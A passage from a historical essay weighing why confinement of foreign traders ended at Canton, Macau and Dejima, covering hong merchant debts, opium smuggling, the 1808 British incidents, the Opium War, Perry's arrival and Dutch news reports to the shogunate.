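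Jardine, whose firm had about $2 million at stake in Hingtae, reassured his associate in London that the Consoo Fund was legally bound to pay, although the loans broke Chinese law. The guarantee had probably encouraged foreign merchants to lend more than the fund could cover.

The merchants were also behind on payments to the government. In April 1839 the governor-general and the Hoppo told the emperor that the merchants owed 1,464,282 taels, including part of a pledge made in 1819 for works on the Yellow River. The two officials wanted Kinqua jailed and asked for more time for the others.

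This memorial supports the case for decay, but it doesn't fit well with Van Dyke's claim that revenue kept officials from noticing it. The officials had listed the arrears merchant by merchant, and as early as 1815 their predecessors had told the court that only three or four of the ten hong merchants were really affluent. If rising revenue hid anything from them, it was more likely the conduct of the guards and clerks at the customs posts.

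### A chest of opium on its way ashore

Imperial edicts banned opium in 1729 and 1799, but until about 1820 smugglers landed much of it at Whampoa, where the legal ships anchored. Meissner (2013), in *Van Dyke, Americans and Macao*, summarises an essay in which Van Dyke reconstructs how they did this. The comprador brought fresh food to the ship each day and left with a chest or two of opium in his boat. The customs guards at the ship and the local officials accepted a "connivance" fee. The regulations required the comprador to inform on smugglers and the guards to stop them, so foreigners could smuggle with the help of the men the state relied on to watch them.

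The officials then asked for too much, and in 1819 the compradors went on strike, refusing to supply ships at Whampoa. When the officials did not respond, the compradors moved their business to Lintin, an island near the mouth of the river. Grant gives more weight to a crackdown in 1821, which drove the opium ships to Lintin. Both explanations may be right, since the strike came first and the crackdown gave foreigners another reason to leave.

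Opium ships from India unloaded their chests at Lintin into storage ships that stayed at anchor. Financial History (2023) describes how a foreign merchant at Canton then sold a chit to a Chinese broker, who went down to Lintin, collected the opium and sold it on. The merchant could do all his business from the factories without bringing any opium to Canton.

Officials charged much lower duties on ships carrying rice because the province needed food, but this also made smuggling cheaper. A captain could unload contraband at Lintin, take on rice there, pay the lower charges at Whampoa and exchange the rice for Chinese exports. Van Dyke suggests that American ships supplied much of this rice from Manila.

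It is uncertain how high in the government the payments reached. An English Company employee said in 1835 that no officer of the Canton government had clean hands. This was hearsay, but most foreigners probably believed it. Keller and Shiue (2020), in *China's Foreign Trade and Investment, 1800-1950*, report that 20 to 30 per cent of government officials used opium in the 1830s. Grant sees a connection with the loans. Officials had ignored the ban on lending and even helped foreigners collect the debts. Some foreigners concluded that any Chinese prohibition was just an excuse to ask for a higher fee.

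The import figures below come from Keller and Shiue for the first two rows and from The Victorian Web for the others. A chest held very roughly 140 pounds.

| Period | Opium imported | Value | Value per chest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1773 | 140,000 pounds, or about 1,000 chests | | |
| Early 1820s | About ten times as much | | |
| 1834–35 | 20,089 chests | $11,758,779 | $585 |
| 1835–36 | 26,018 chests | $17,106,903 | $658 |

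Financial History reports that imports nearly quadrupled in a decade, a steeper rise than these figures suggest, though a low starting year could explain the difference. Between the last two rows, the quantity rose by 30 per cent in a year and the price rose too, so buyers wanted even more than the smugglers were bringing. According to Grant, opium made up two-thirds of the value of all British imports into China from 1833 to 1842. Most of Britain's sales there therefore bypassed the hong merchants, the Hoppo and the duties.

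### The disputed drain of silver

For most of Canton's history, silver flowed into China to pay for tea and silk. In the usual account, opium reversed the flow. The Victorian Web puts China's net loss at about $15 million a year by the mid-1830s and blames British policy directly. The estimate seems too high, because all the opium sold in 1835–36 came to $17.1 million, and British merchants spent a good part of their opium money on tea.

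Recent work also questions the cause. Irigoin, in *A 'Trojan Horse' in Daoguang China*, argues that China took in less silver partly because the quality of imported silver coins fell after the 1820s, which reduced Chinese demand for them. *China inside out* (Irigoin, Kobayashi and Chilosi, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a large new dataset of silver prices and trade from the 1820s to the 1870s. It links silver flows to which coins people preferred and which they could get. It also finds that merchants relied on bills of exchange when good coin was scarce, which allowed exports to keep growing.

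This weakens one step in the argument for collapse, though it doesn't show that the opium trade was smaller. A shortage of silver at Canton is poor evidence that smuggling was bankrupting the country if bad coinage partly caused the shortage and merchants had found another way to pay.

### Private traders and the end of the Company's monopoly

The English Company wanted to keep trading at Canton every year, so it had reason to restrain other British subjects there. In 1779 its men formally warned the frigate's captain, John Panton, that they would hold him responsible for any damage to their business. They had less success with Abraham Leslie, one of their own junior surgeons, who stood to lose $11,000 when the merchant Coqua became insolvent. Leslie seized Coqua's premises with loaded pistols, several Indian sailors and some large dogs, and put up a flag announcing that he would stay until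 he was paid. He stayed for two years, and Chinese officials asked the Company almost every month why it could not make him obey. Leslie eventually accepted $17,500 but still refused to leave, so the authorities arrested and deported him.

Men like Leslie were a nuisance while the Company dominated British trade. Van Dyke (2012) and John Wills note in *Americans and Macao* that by the 1820s there were many more private traders from India, and contraband was growing fast. Americans also traded outside any company. According to *Dealing in Debt*, Canton merchants were so eager for American silver that they increasingly sold to Americans on credit, and this credit also helped move opium.

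Parliament ended the Company's monopoly in 1834. Wakeman (2008), in *The Canton trade and the Opium War*, dates the system's chain of subordination from 1760 to that year, although the Qing kept the rules in force until 1842. With the monopoly gone, the hong merchants lost their largest and steadiest customer and their lender of last resort. The Company had often rescued its trading partners with loans, expecting them to repay out of its next tea contracts. Foreign creditors had been counting on the same contracts when they agreed to wait for the guild to pay a bankrupt merchant's debts.

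New British buyers entered the market, and tea prices rose sharply. Silk piece goods tripled in price between 1833 and 1838. The Company still had about $2 million at Canton, which it lent to the newcomers to buy tea. Competition among importers pushed down the price of everything they brought except opium, and their most willing customers were the hong merchants most desperate for cash. By 1836 suppliers of black tea demanded cash or security before delivering even the tea they had already sold. Hingtae failed at the start of the international financial crisis of 1837.

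This sequence is good evidence that the monopoly had been supporting the merchants' credit, but weaker evidence that private traders caused the opium trade. The Company sold opium in India while its officers kept order at Canton. In 1834–35 it sent 10,107 chests from Calcutta to China, about half of that year's total.

Private creditors also turned to their government. In February 1838 Charles Elliot, then superintendent of trade, told the foreign secretary, Lord Palmerston, that China had in effect guaranteed the hong merchants' debts in return for the restrictions foreigners endured. A commercial debt had become a claim by one state on another. Decay inside the system could thus help cause a war, even if it was not enough to end the system by itself.

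### Signs that the system still worked

The legal trade was still growing when the war came. Zhao (2018), in *Global trade in the nineteenth century*, a review of a book by the historian John D. Wong, says that the Canton system "worked efficiently until 1840". In Zhao's view, the court had given up direct control of overseas trade and left hong merchants to deal with foreigners as they saw fit, which let them form lasting partnerships. The claim of efficiency is hard to accept for the last few years before the war, when credit had frozen and several guarantors were insolvent, but foreigners kept coming to Canton to buy goods.

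Wong studies Howqua II, whom he calls Houqua. Houqua made the English Company dependent on him for tea, worked with American merchants to offset its influence, and invested in the United States. After the Canton System ended, his descendants still drew interest on those investments, and his capital supported his American partners' firm until 1891. Van Dyke himself praised Wong's book for showing how Houqua "effectively outwitted the prevailing commercial politics".

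Houqua's success shows that the rules did not ruin every merchant. It is less convincing as a defence of the system, because he succeeded partly by putting money where Chinese officials could not take it. The guarantee depended on rich merchants whose property officials could seize, but Houqua, the richest of them, was moving some of his wealth abroad, and most of his colleagues had little left.

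The events of 1839 are a better reply. The emperor sent Lin Zexu to Canton as a special commissioner to end the opium trade. When foreigners ignored his requests, Lin used the power that confinement still gave him. Brewminate's *The End of China's Canton Trade System* describes an attempt to cut off tea exports, which officials thought Britain could not do without, and a blockade of the factories by troops and ships. The foreigners surrendered more than 20,000 chests of opium, which Lin destroyed. Smugglers had moved their stock beyond the reach of Canton's officials, but they still lived in rented buildings beside the river, where Lin could blockade them and force them to hand it over.

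The seizure equaled most of a year's imports at the 1835–36 level, so confinement had kept some of its force. But it took Lin, a commissioner from Beijing who was angry with nearly all the local officials and merchants, to use it. The compradors, guards and hong merchants who were supposed to stop smuggling had not done so for decades. Lin also shut down the house of Takqua, the last hong merchant to be licensed, for letting unlicensed dealers sell tea to foreigners under its name.

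### Whether the system would have fallen without a war

If the system was going to collapse anyway, there should be evidence that hong merchants were defaulting with nobody to replace them, that foreigners were moving their legal trade elsewhere, or that the court was voluntarily giving up the single port. There is evidence only for the first, and it is partial. The guild had paid little of the Hingtae and Kinqua debts when war broke out. British creditors got the rest from a $3 million payment under the peace treaty, of which $1,266,102 went to Hingtae's creditors. Because the war interrupted the instalments, nobody can tell whether the merchants would have met them.

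Insolvency was not new, either. Roy (2017), in *Chinese Merchants in the Eighteenth Century*, notes that some of the biggest Canton firms of the period already had unsustainable debts and that political connections helped them stay in business. The guild had survived the failures of 1780 and a larger set in 1810. Each time, officials had changed the rules and spread the debts over several years. They were still improvising in the 1830s, with trial licences and the joint committee on Hingtae. The court had also debated legalising and taxing opium, which would have brought the largest British import back under the customs.

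The evidence is therefore much stronger for the ruin of the guild than for the end of confinement. Officials could have replaced every hong merchant, or dropped the collective guarantee, and still kept foreigners at Canton. Jardine, who knew the merchants' accounts as well as any foreigner, wrote in 1837 that if the creditors broke the whole guild, the Hoppo would quickly license six or eight more merchants at 40,000 taels each, and that they too would fail in a few years.

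## The view that outside force ended confinement

Confinement ended at Canton in 1842, at Macau in 1849 and on Dejima in the second half of the 1850s. Bad debts and opium cannot explain why the three endings came so close together, because Nagasaki had no guild of insolvent guarantors and no opium ships offshore. But each ending followed a visit from Western warships or a neighbour's defeat by them. On this view, the merchants were never strong enough to break the rules themselves, and confinement ended when European and American governments became able to break them by force and decided it was worth doing.

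Foreign powers were able to end confinement by force well before they decided to do so. Two incidents in the autumn of 1808, during Britain's war with Napoleon, show how much difference that made.

### HMS Phaeton at Nagasaki

The Dutch were then under French control, which made their ships targets for the Royal Navy. The frigate HMS *Phaeton*, under Captain Fleetwood Pellew, set out to capture the Dutch ships that sailed to Japan each year. According to an early retelling of the Dutch chief's account in the online archive HK in Texts, none had sailed that year. Pellew carried his search into Nagasaki harbour.

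Pellew entered the harbour under a Dutch flag. Samurai Archives' *Phaeton Incident*, which follows the work of the historian Noell Wilson, recounts that Japanese inspectors went out to meet the ship with some of the Dutch from Dejima. British sailors seized the Dutchmen at gunpoint. Pellew demanded water and food, and threatened to kill a hostage and burn the Japanese and Chinese ships in the harbour. He had 48 guns and about 250 men. The nearest Japanese battery had seven cannon, and most of the harbour's guns were about a century old. Policy required 1,000 men on guard through the summer trading season, but the domain of Saga, whose turn it was, had left only 50 or 60 because nobody expected a Dutch ship so late in the year.

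The magistrate, Matsudaira Yasuhira, considered several ways of destroying the frigate but did not have the men for any of them. He sent out water, two cows, four sheep and other provisions. The British released their captives and left the next morning. Matsudaira killed himself that night, and a few hours later 8,000 soldiers arrived from Fukuoka, the domain that shared guard duty with Saga.

The magistrate could not control Pellew with the methods that had worked on the Dutch. Cutting a copper quota or threatening expulsion would have had no effect, because Pellew wanted no copper and was leaving anyway, and refusing him food would have put the hostages and the shipping at risk. But Pellew had no interest in changing Japan's trading rules, and the Dutch returned to Dejima and lived under those rules for almost another half-century.

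The shogunate put Saga's daimyo under house arrest for about three months and ordered the two commanders of the forts to kill themselves. Its reforms were less drastic. In 1809 officials tested temple bells as an alarm, but many people mistook them for the fire alarm. The two domains supplied less than half the extra ammunition the shogunate had demanded, and they didn't have enough gunpowder to fire even that much.

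### Admiral Drury at Macau

*The Imperial Edict of the Qianlong Emperor and the Second Occupation* (Murao, 2023) notes that the *Phaeton* had been off Macau in August, exactly a month before a larger British force arrived. British officials in India feared that France would seize the town and use it to attack the China trade. The English Company's committee at Canton assured them that any Chinese objections would be "of a temporary nature". *Drury's Occupation of Macau and China's Response to Early Modern Imperialism* (Wakeman, 2004) describes what happened next.

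Admiral William Drury reached Macau on 11 September 1808. Ten days later, against the wishes of the Portuguese governor, he landed 300 marines and Indian soldiers, who took over the forts. The governor-general at Canton, Wu Xiongguang, stopped all British trade and refused to meet him. According to Chiculture, a Hong Kong educational site, the Jiaqing emperor also cut off Macau's food. The Chinese assembled an army that Wakeman puts at 80,000 men. They closed the river with a double line of junks, but three British warships still got as far as Whampoa.

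Drury then ordered all British merchant ships to leave the river within 48 hours. The Company's captains would not leave on his order alone. Early in December, twelve of the fourteen signed a letter asking the committee to make a peaceful overture before they were drawn into "a serious War". Chinese officials told the committee's president that trade would resume if the troops left and that they would drive the troops out if they stayed. Drury apparently tried once more to break through the barricade, on 18 December, and retreated under artillery fire. Two days later he embarked his men, and within a week trade had resumed.

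Each government thought its own representative had misjudged how much force to use. Lord Minto, the governor-general of India, wrote that he had never contemplated actual hostilities. The emperor exiled Wu to the far northwest for being too slow to fight.

Wakeman largely accepts an older French judgment that China in these years could make a great European power back down. Drury's withdrawal from Macau is better evidence of the power of a trade stoppage than of Chinese military strength, since he had no orders to fight a war. By Wakeman's account, the trade in tea and opium provided up to a sixth of the British Crown's income, and holding Macau was not worth risking that.

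Lord Macartney, who led Britain's first embassy to China in 1793, had already weighed the same risk. In a well-known passage, he wrote that a few frigates could destroy China's coastal shipping in a few weeks. *Going to War against the Middle Kingdom* points out that he was arguing against war. Macartney expected it to ruin sales of British woollens and Indian cotton and opium, and to deprive Britain of raw silk and tea. If he was right about the frigates, Britain could have seriously harmed China almost fifty years before it chose to.

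### Lord Napier's two frigates

The next British challenge came from Lord Napier, who wanted to change the rules but had not been told to use force. He arrived in July 1834 as the first chief superintendent of trade, a post London had created to replace the Company's committee. Gao's *Prelude to the Opium War* describes how Napier went up to Canton without a permit and refused to communicate through the hong merchants. He wrote directly to the governor-general, Lu Kun, without the heading that would have made his letter a petition. Officials at the city gate repeatedly refused to take it.

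The hong merchants stopped the trade before Lu threatened to, as Napier reported to London in a letter reproduced by HK in Texts. The Spectator reported the following February that officials had also forbidden Chinese people to supply or serve him. Napier called in two frigates, the *Imogene* and the *Andromache*, which exchanged fire with the forts at the Bocca Tigris on 7 September and sailed past them. A Chinese official paper from the standoff describes plans to block the river behind the ships, and more than a hundred boats packed with saltpetre, sulphur and straw for a fire attack.

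On 19 September the superintendents' surgeon and William Jardine, acting for Napier, agreed with the hong merchants that Napier and the frigates would leave and trade would reopen at once. According to the HK in Texts chronology, which records this agreement, Napier was already ill when he reached Macau a week later. He died there on 11 October.

Officials had again succeeded with the methods they used in 1808. The forts had failed both times, so the cost of losing the trade was still the effective barrier. Napier had asked Palmerston to force the Chinese to recognise his authority, but Gao cites Glenn Melancon's finding that the British government had no policy of aggression toward China in 1834. As late as 1838, London rejected a plan for closer policing of British sailors at Canton because it would infringe Chinese sovereignty.

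### War on the coast and in the rivers

Lin Zexu relied on the same pressure in 1839 when he blockaded the factories to make foreigners surrender their opium, and at first it worked. But Charles Elliot, the superintendent of trade, had promised the owners that the British government would compensate them. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz explains in The New York Review of Books that the opium was worth about £2 million and Parliament would not pay for it, so Elliot's only way out was a war to make China pay. The cabinet decided on war on 1 October 1839, and an expedition reached Chinese waters the following June.

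China could not turn this force back by stopping trade with the British, who had come to block China's own trade. They planned to shell coastal cities and threaten the grain that went north to feed the capital. In the summer of 1842, British ships went up the Yangzi River and troops took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal crosses the river. This threatened Beijing's food supply, a tactic Chinese officials had long used against Macau.

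Steamships helped the British get so far inland. Education About Asia, describing essays by the historian Peter Perdue, explains that the Qing could control foreign traders because the traders' ships depended on Chinese pilots, until shallow-draft steamships arrived and ensured a British victory. The best known of these was the *Nemesis*, the first steam warship Britain used in action, according to MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Rise & Fall of the Canton Trade System Gallery*. A steamer could work in shallow water without waiting for the wind, and could tow sailing warships against the current.

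Steam probably helped the British win faster and advance further inland, but it seems unlikely to have decided the outcome. Sailing warships had passed the river forts in 1808 and 1834. In the introduction to *Imperial Twilight* (2018), excerpted in Far Outliers' *Origins of the Opium War* (2022), the historian Stephen Platt writes that a British win was never in serious doubt. China had a long coast but no seagoing navy, because it had not needed one for more than a century.

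Britain and China signed a treaty aboard HMS *Cornwallis* at Nanjing on 29 August 1842. Its text, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces in *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, replaces the Canton system almost rule by rule.

| Under the Canton system | Under the Treaty of Nanjing |
|---|---|
| Trade at Canton only | Trade at Canton, Amoy, Fuzhou, Ningbo and Shanghai |
| No foreign women, and limits on when and where merchants could stay | British subjects may live in the five ports with their families |
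| Main goods bought and sold through hong merchants | Trade with "whatever persons they please" |
| Petitions to officials through hong merchants | British consuls deal with officials, using forms of address that imply equality |
| Fees open to argument | A published tariff |
| Punishment for Chinese who served foreigners or dealt with them improperly | An amnesty for Chinese who had lived under, dealt with or served the British |

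China also ceded Hong Kong and agreed to pay $21 million, including $6 million for the opium. The amnesty pardoned Chinese people for giving foreigners the kind of help for which Liu Yabian, the translator of Flint's petition, had been executed.

### Why Britain chose war in 1839

Some historians have thought the Opium War unavoidable. *Creating the Opium War* (2020) describes one school, associated with Fairbank, that attributed the war to a clash between a conservative East and a progressive West. Chen, in *Merchants of War and Peace* (2017), and Platt both reject this view and treat the war as a choice Britain might not have made, though they disagree about who was most responsible.

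Chen traces the idea of war to a group of British private traders called the Warlike party at Canton, led by Jardine and his partner James Matheson. Matheson owned a newspaper, the *Canton Register*, which began to call for force in 1830. In May 1831 the governor, Zhu Guizhen, had a portrait of George IV uncovered in the English factory and then turned the back of his chair to it. The *Register* treated this as an insult to the nation. Members of the party went to London to lobby in 1835 and 1839. Chen counts at least four meetings with Palmerston, and says Jardine and Matheson gave him a war plan and information on China's weak defences.

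They were also lucky in their timing. The Whig government had no majority of its own and had narrowly survived attempts to bring it down in 1838 and 1839. It needed the votes of the Radicals, who represented northern manufacturing towns allied with the Canton lobby. Chen calls the overlap between this crisis and the one over opium pure coincidence. Not every trader agreed with the lobby. A rival group, the Pacific party, argued in its own newspaper that China was entitled to set its own trade policy and that merchants should obey the Canton regulations.

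Platt puts more weight on blunders, especially Elliot's. In his account, Elliot kept expecting China to legalise opium long after the court had decided against it. Lin's blockade alarmed him more than it did the merchants, and he made a promise that his government could not afford. Platt's account builds to a Commons debate in April 1840, when a motion to censure the government over its handling of China failed by 271 votes to 262. George Thomas Staunton, who as a boy had read the inscriptions at Macau in 1794, was by then Britain's leading expert on China and might have swayed the few votes needed. He had criticised Napier's conduct in 1834 but now spoke for the war.

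Chen (2020), in a review of Platt's book, objects that putting Elliot at the centre makes the war mainly about compensation for opium, when the traders had wanted war for years. Pomeranz objects instead that the censure motion concerned only the government's earlier instructions to Elliot, and that the Tories continued the war after they took office. He thinks war was far from inevitable in August 1839 but likely soon, because British contempt for China had been growing for decades and the groups pressing for more access would not have given up.

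Pomeranz's position seems the strongest. Elliot's promise explains why war came in 1839, but not why a British government would consider war at all. By then the interests that Macartney had counted as reasons for peace no longer favoured it. Opium taxes brought in about 15 per cent of British India's revenue from 1839 on. The chambers of commerce of Manchester, Liverpool and Glasgow calculated that India earned about £3 million a year from exports to China, mostly opium, and spent much of it on British goods. India also supplied troops and a base much closer to China than Britain was. Because opium was sold from ships off the coast, closing Canton no longer stopped Britain's most valuable sales.

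The English Company had also gone. Its captains had pressed for peace in 1808 because a war would have wrecked their business, but in 1839 the most vocal merchants at Canton expected a war to improve theirs. This complicates the claim that confinement ended from outside, because these merchants, the Warlike party, lived in the factories and knew the Chinese coast from selling opium along it. They could not have broken the Canton system without the British government, which they helped persuade to go to war.

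### Governor Amaral and the Chinese customs at Macau

Macau's old arrangement did not last long after the British victory. Hong Kong, a free port under British rule, was drawing trade away, and in 1845 Lisbon declared Macau a free port too. Free-port status was hard to reconcile with the Chinese customs house, which had been in the town since 1688 and had four posts for inspecting ships and collecting duties, according to Chiculture.

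João Maria Ferreira do Amaral arrived in Macau as governor in 1846 with orders to make it a real colony. He stopped paying the ground rent and taxed Chinese residents. In 1847 the Portuguese began building a fort on the island of Taipa. According to Chiculture, they also took over the Chinese villages between the town wall and the Border Gate. In March 1849 Amaral expelled the customs officers. On 22 August, a group of Chinese men killed him as he was riding near the Border Gate and carried off his head and his only hand. Three days later a small Portuguese force captured a Chinese fort beyond the gate.

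Chinese officials had cut off Macau's food over much less, but after 1842 they had reason to fear that a quarrel with one European power would bring in others. Portugal was no stronger in the 1840s than it had been a century earlier, so Amaral's success probably owed more to Britain's victory than to his own soldiers. He was also acting for Lisbon rather than for the town's more cautious council.

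A treaty of 1887 recognised Portugal's right to occupy and govern Macau permanently but did not settle its boundaries. The Qing maintained that the town ended at its old wall, while Portugal claimed the whole peninsula and several islands. Talks in 1909 failed, and the dynasty fell before the two sides agreed.

### Commodore Perry and the end of Dejima

In Japan, the force that ended confinement came from the United States, which had never had an enclave there. Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy anchored near the mouth of Edo Bay on 8 July 1853 with four warships, two of them steamers. He carried a letter from the president asking for trade, coal and better treatment of shipwrecked sailors. Japanese officials told him to go to Nagasaki, but he refused, delivered the letter near Edo and promised to return for an answer. Much of Edo's rice came by sea through the same waters, so a hostile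 squadron could have caused severe food shortages in the shogun's capital.

The shogun died on 27 July. That same day, according to The Japan Times (2018), his chief official, Abe Masahiro, summoned a man from Saga and asked whether the regional lord's domain could make about 200 iron cannon for the shogunate. Saga had been disgraced over the *Phaeton*, and some of its people had later taken up Western military methods, as Takeo City's *The Phaeton Incident* recounts.

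Perry returned in February 1854 with a larger squadron. The treaty he obtained on 31 March opened two small ports, Shimoda and Hakodate, to American ships in need of supplies. It did not yet allow ordinary trade, but it exempted Americans in those ports from the restrictions and confinement imposed on the Dutch and Chinese at Nagasaki.

The Dutch soon got better terms too. Agreements in the winter of 1855–56 allowed them to leave Dejima freely, and treaties with five Western powers in 1858 opened Nagasaki and other ports to general trade from 1859. The trading post had lost its purpose, and by the end of the decade a Dutch consulate had replaced it.

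### Were the hosts already too weak?

The main objection to this view is that force succeeded only because China and Japan had already weakened. Chen's review of Platt gives plenty of evidence of weakness in China: the long and costly White Lotus rebellions, the corruption that spread while officials were suppressing them, and pirates whom the Qing could not defeat and had to buy off with titles and rank.

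However, most of these problems already existed in 1808. The rebellions had ended only four years earlier, and the pirates were at their worst. That summer the Hoppo asked the English for warships to help fight them, yet Drury withdrew a few months later. China's weakness at sea cannot by itself explain why Britain gave way in 1808 but went to war in 1839. Britain's willingness to fight had changed more. According to *The Drug War*, a review of *Imperial Twilight* in The World of Chinese, Platt thinks the Qing court knew its coast was poorly defended but trusted that foreigners would not endanger such a profitable trade. That trust was reasonable until the 1830s.

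The objection is stronger for the enclave at Canton than for the empire as a whole. Stopping trade there had lost much of its effect before the war, once the Company was gone and opium was selling offshore, so internal decay and outside force together ended confinement.

At Nagasaki, the weakness lay in the defence of the harbour. In *Defensive Positions*, Wilson argues that the shogunate left coastal defence to the daimyo for so long that they came to rival it as the country's military representative to the outside world, and that this helped bring down the shogunate in 1868. Jennings doubts the second claim in a review, *Noell Wilson, Defensive Positions*. Jennings argues that the daimyo's duty to guard the coast had been a sign that they accepted Tokugawa rule, and that the shogunate angered many of them when it tried to take direct control of coastal defence in the mid-nineteenth century.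 If Jennings is right, some of the weakness that the objection treats as a cause of foreign success resulted from the shogunate's efforts to prepare for the foreign threat.

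## Whether confinement kept the hosts from seeing the danger

Most of the shogunate's news of Europe came through Dejima. Historians disagree about how well such enclaves informed their hosts of foreign threats. In the older view, which Fairbank made popular for China, officials looked down on Europeans as mere traders and so never studied the states behind them. Others see the enclaves as observation posts. *Paper Trails* repeats a suggestion that Japan tolerated the Dutch post mainly for the intelligence it supplied.

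A government can be unprepared for a danger because nobody tells it, because its officials do not pass the news upward, or because it hears the news and does too little. Only the first two would support the view that confinement kept the hosts from seeing the danger.

### The Dutch news reports

Matsukata explains in *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism* that the shogunate told the Dutch in 1666 to put their yearly news in writing. When a ship came in, the interpreters questioned the Dutch chief, wrote up his answers in Japanese and had him sign the result, which few chiefs could have read.

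In the seventeenth century the shogunate could check what the Dutch told it against reports from Chinese captains at Nagasaki and news that came through Korea and Ryukyu. In 1683 officials learned from a Siamese junk that Chinese soldiers fleeing the Qing had taken over Cambodia. The magistrate sent interpreters to ask the Dutch about it and was angry that they had not already reported it. From the next year, the Dutch took more care to report their news from Siam as soon as their ship arrived.

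The shogunate's own trade limits weakened this check. The rules of 1715 allowed one Siamese junk a year, and Dutch ships stopped calling at Siam on their way to Japan. As junks from Southeast Asia stopped coming, the Dutch became almost the only source of news about India and Europe. Edo had also grown less curious. In 1689 the governor-general at Batavia wondered why nobody at court had asked about recent events in Europe, including a revolution in England. The shogun Tsunayoshi asked the Dutch many questions, but about such things as how many children the chief had.

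In November 1758 the Dutch chief, Herbert Vermeulen, told Batavia that he had made use of a war in Bengal, where the English had defeated the ruler at Plassey the year before. He used the fighting to explain why the Dutch had brought so little Bengal silk, which was unprofitable anyway, and to support his request for permission for a third ship the next year. He wrote that the Japanese "would believe almost everything". He did not contradict them when they concluded that the Bengalis were suffering because they had let in so many European nations, and that Japan was safe because it dealt only with the Dutch.

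He was boasting to his superiors and may have exaggerated how easily he fooled anyone, but Nagasaki did leave Bengal out of that year's report to Edo. The shogunate first read about the war in 1760, as the reason for a shortage of goods. The 1765 report said that the Dutch had driven the king of Kandy, in Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), from his capital, and in 1766 the shogunate learned that the English had won the war in Bengal and taken land. Edo therefore had news of two European companies conquering territory in Asia, but Matsukata finds no evidence of how it responded to the news from Ceylon.

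The Dutch hid the most when the bad news was about their own country. French armies overran the Netherlands in 1795, and in 1806 Napoleon made his brother Louis its king. The 1809 report said that Louis had been adopted into the Dutch royal family. In 1817 the Dutch reported that he had died and that the Prince of Orange had succeeded him, although Louis was still alive. Nagasaki officials had other sources after a Russian envoy came in 1804 and the *Phaeton* in 1808, and they questioned the Dutch chief, Hendrik Doeff, closely about what they had heard. He admitted that the prince was in exile in England, and that the United States had become independent, which had happened decades earlier.

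### Dutch learning and the Siebold affair

Japanese scholars could also learn about Europe from books, which were harder for the Dutch to slant. According to *The Study Of The Dutch Language In Japan* (de Groot, 2005), the interpreters had to swear a blood oath of secrecy, but Western science got through anyway. The National Diet Library describes interpreters who studied medicine or physics, took Japanese students and translated books. In the eighteenth century the shogunate itself began encouraging scholars to look for practical knowledge in *rangaku*, or Dutch learning. The Association for Asian Studies essay lists some of what they took from it, including perspective in painting, new mapmaking methods and sun-centred astronomy.

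The best-known result was a translation of an anatomy book. In 1771 the physicians Sugita Genpaku and Maeno Ryōtaku brought a Dutch edition of a German textbook to a dissection they watched near Edo. They found that its plates matched the body and that the Chinese-style texts they had learned from did not. Few people in Edo could read Dutch, so they and their friends worked through the book almost word by word and published their translation in 1774. The historian Yokoyama Yoshinori, whom Matsukata cites, finds that around 1800 Dutch learning spread from medicine to other subjects, including military science.

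The shogunate wanted to bring this knowledge in without letting knowledge of Japan out, and in 1828 it discovered a serious leak. Philipp Franz von Siebold, a German physician, had come to Dejima in 1823. On the journey to Edo in 1826 he befriended the court astronomer and librarian, who later helped him copy a map of Ezo, the region north of Japan's main island. According to an account quoted in *Paper Trails*, Siebold was warned of a search in December 1828, spent a night finishing the copy and gave it to the Dutch chief for the archives. Officials imprisoned his known Japanese students and friends, some of whom died in prison, and banished Siebold for life in October 1829.

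The account describes Siebold's purpose as purely scientific. This is hard to reconcile with the National Diet Library's statement that the government at Batavia had sent him to gather information on Japan. Officials had good reason to guard maps of the north, because Russians had raided there after Japan refused them trade. But the people they arrested included some who knew more about Europe than almost anyone else in Japan.

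### How news of the Opium War reached Edo

In 1825 the shogunate ordered coastal forces to drive away foreign ships, partly because of the *Phaeton*. In 1837 those forces drove away the *Morrison*, an American merchant ship that was bringing home Japanese castaways. Officials wrongly thought the ship was part of a British threat.

News of the war in China led the shogunate to reconsider. Matsukata (2011), in *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun*, writes that from 1840 the Dutch government at Batavia sent a special report on the war each year, in addition to the usual one. That year the shogunate also told the Nagasaki magistrate to forward the Dutch text of the ordinary reports along with the translation, which let Edo check the interpreters' work. The University of Tokyo's *Tell us of the Opium War* (2013) explains that the interpreters had never met words such as "treaty" and "colony",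 and that many passages in their translations of the special reports are hard to follow.

On 20 July 1842 a new Dutch chief, Pieter Bik, told officials at Nagasaki that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports after its war with China. On 28 August, 39 days later, the shogunate withdrew the 1825 order and told its coastal forces to give foreign ships firewood, water and other supplies. Britain and China signed the Treaty of Nanjing the next day. Little is known about the senior councillors' discussions, and Matsukata says only that Bik's warning seems to have been the immediate cause of the change.

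This is the best evidence that an enclave could work as an observation post, but it also shows a limit, because the people at Nagasaki had a better sense of British power than the government they reported to. In 1843 the shogunate forbade foreigners to survey the Japanese coast and expected the Dutch chief, Bik, to make the English obey. Bik thought this was impossible, and even the interpreters agreed that the instructions were absurd.

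### The Dutch king's warning

Dutch officials suspected that their news was not getting through. The governor-general, Pierre Merkus, complained in August 1843 that even trivial matters went through many subordinates before they reached the court. The colonial minister in The Hague, J. C. Baud, wanted to bypass the Nagasaki officials and advised King Willem II to write directly to the shogun. Siebold, by then the king's adviser on Japan, prepared drafts. The Dutch meant to send a major-general with the letter, but he asked for too much money and the treasury was nearly empty, so the chief on Dejima had to hand it to the officials at Nagasaki.

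The Dutch king's letter arrived on 15 August 1844 with a Dutch translation of the Treaty of Nanjing. It described Britain's search for markets and the disaster in China, and warned that turning trading ships away by force would lead to war. The king advised, "Soften your laws against foreigners." He said he had no selfish motive, and some historians have believed him. The warning was sound, but Matsukata finds from Dutch government papers that ministers mainly wanted to know whether the order of 1842 meant Japan was about to let in their competitors. Tanaka van Daalen, who studies the Dutch interpreters, likewise counts the letter among several meant to discover what the Japanese authorities really intended.

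At least one official appears to have understood the danger. In a letter that may not be authentic, the Nagasaki magistrate Izawa Masayoshi wrote that Britain and France wanted trade rather than land, and that a violent response would have unimaginable results. But he also called the Dutch sly and said that Japan should drive out British or French ships if they came.

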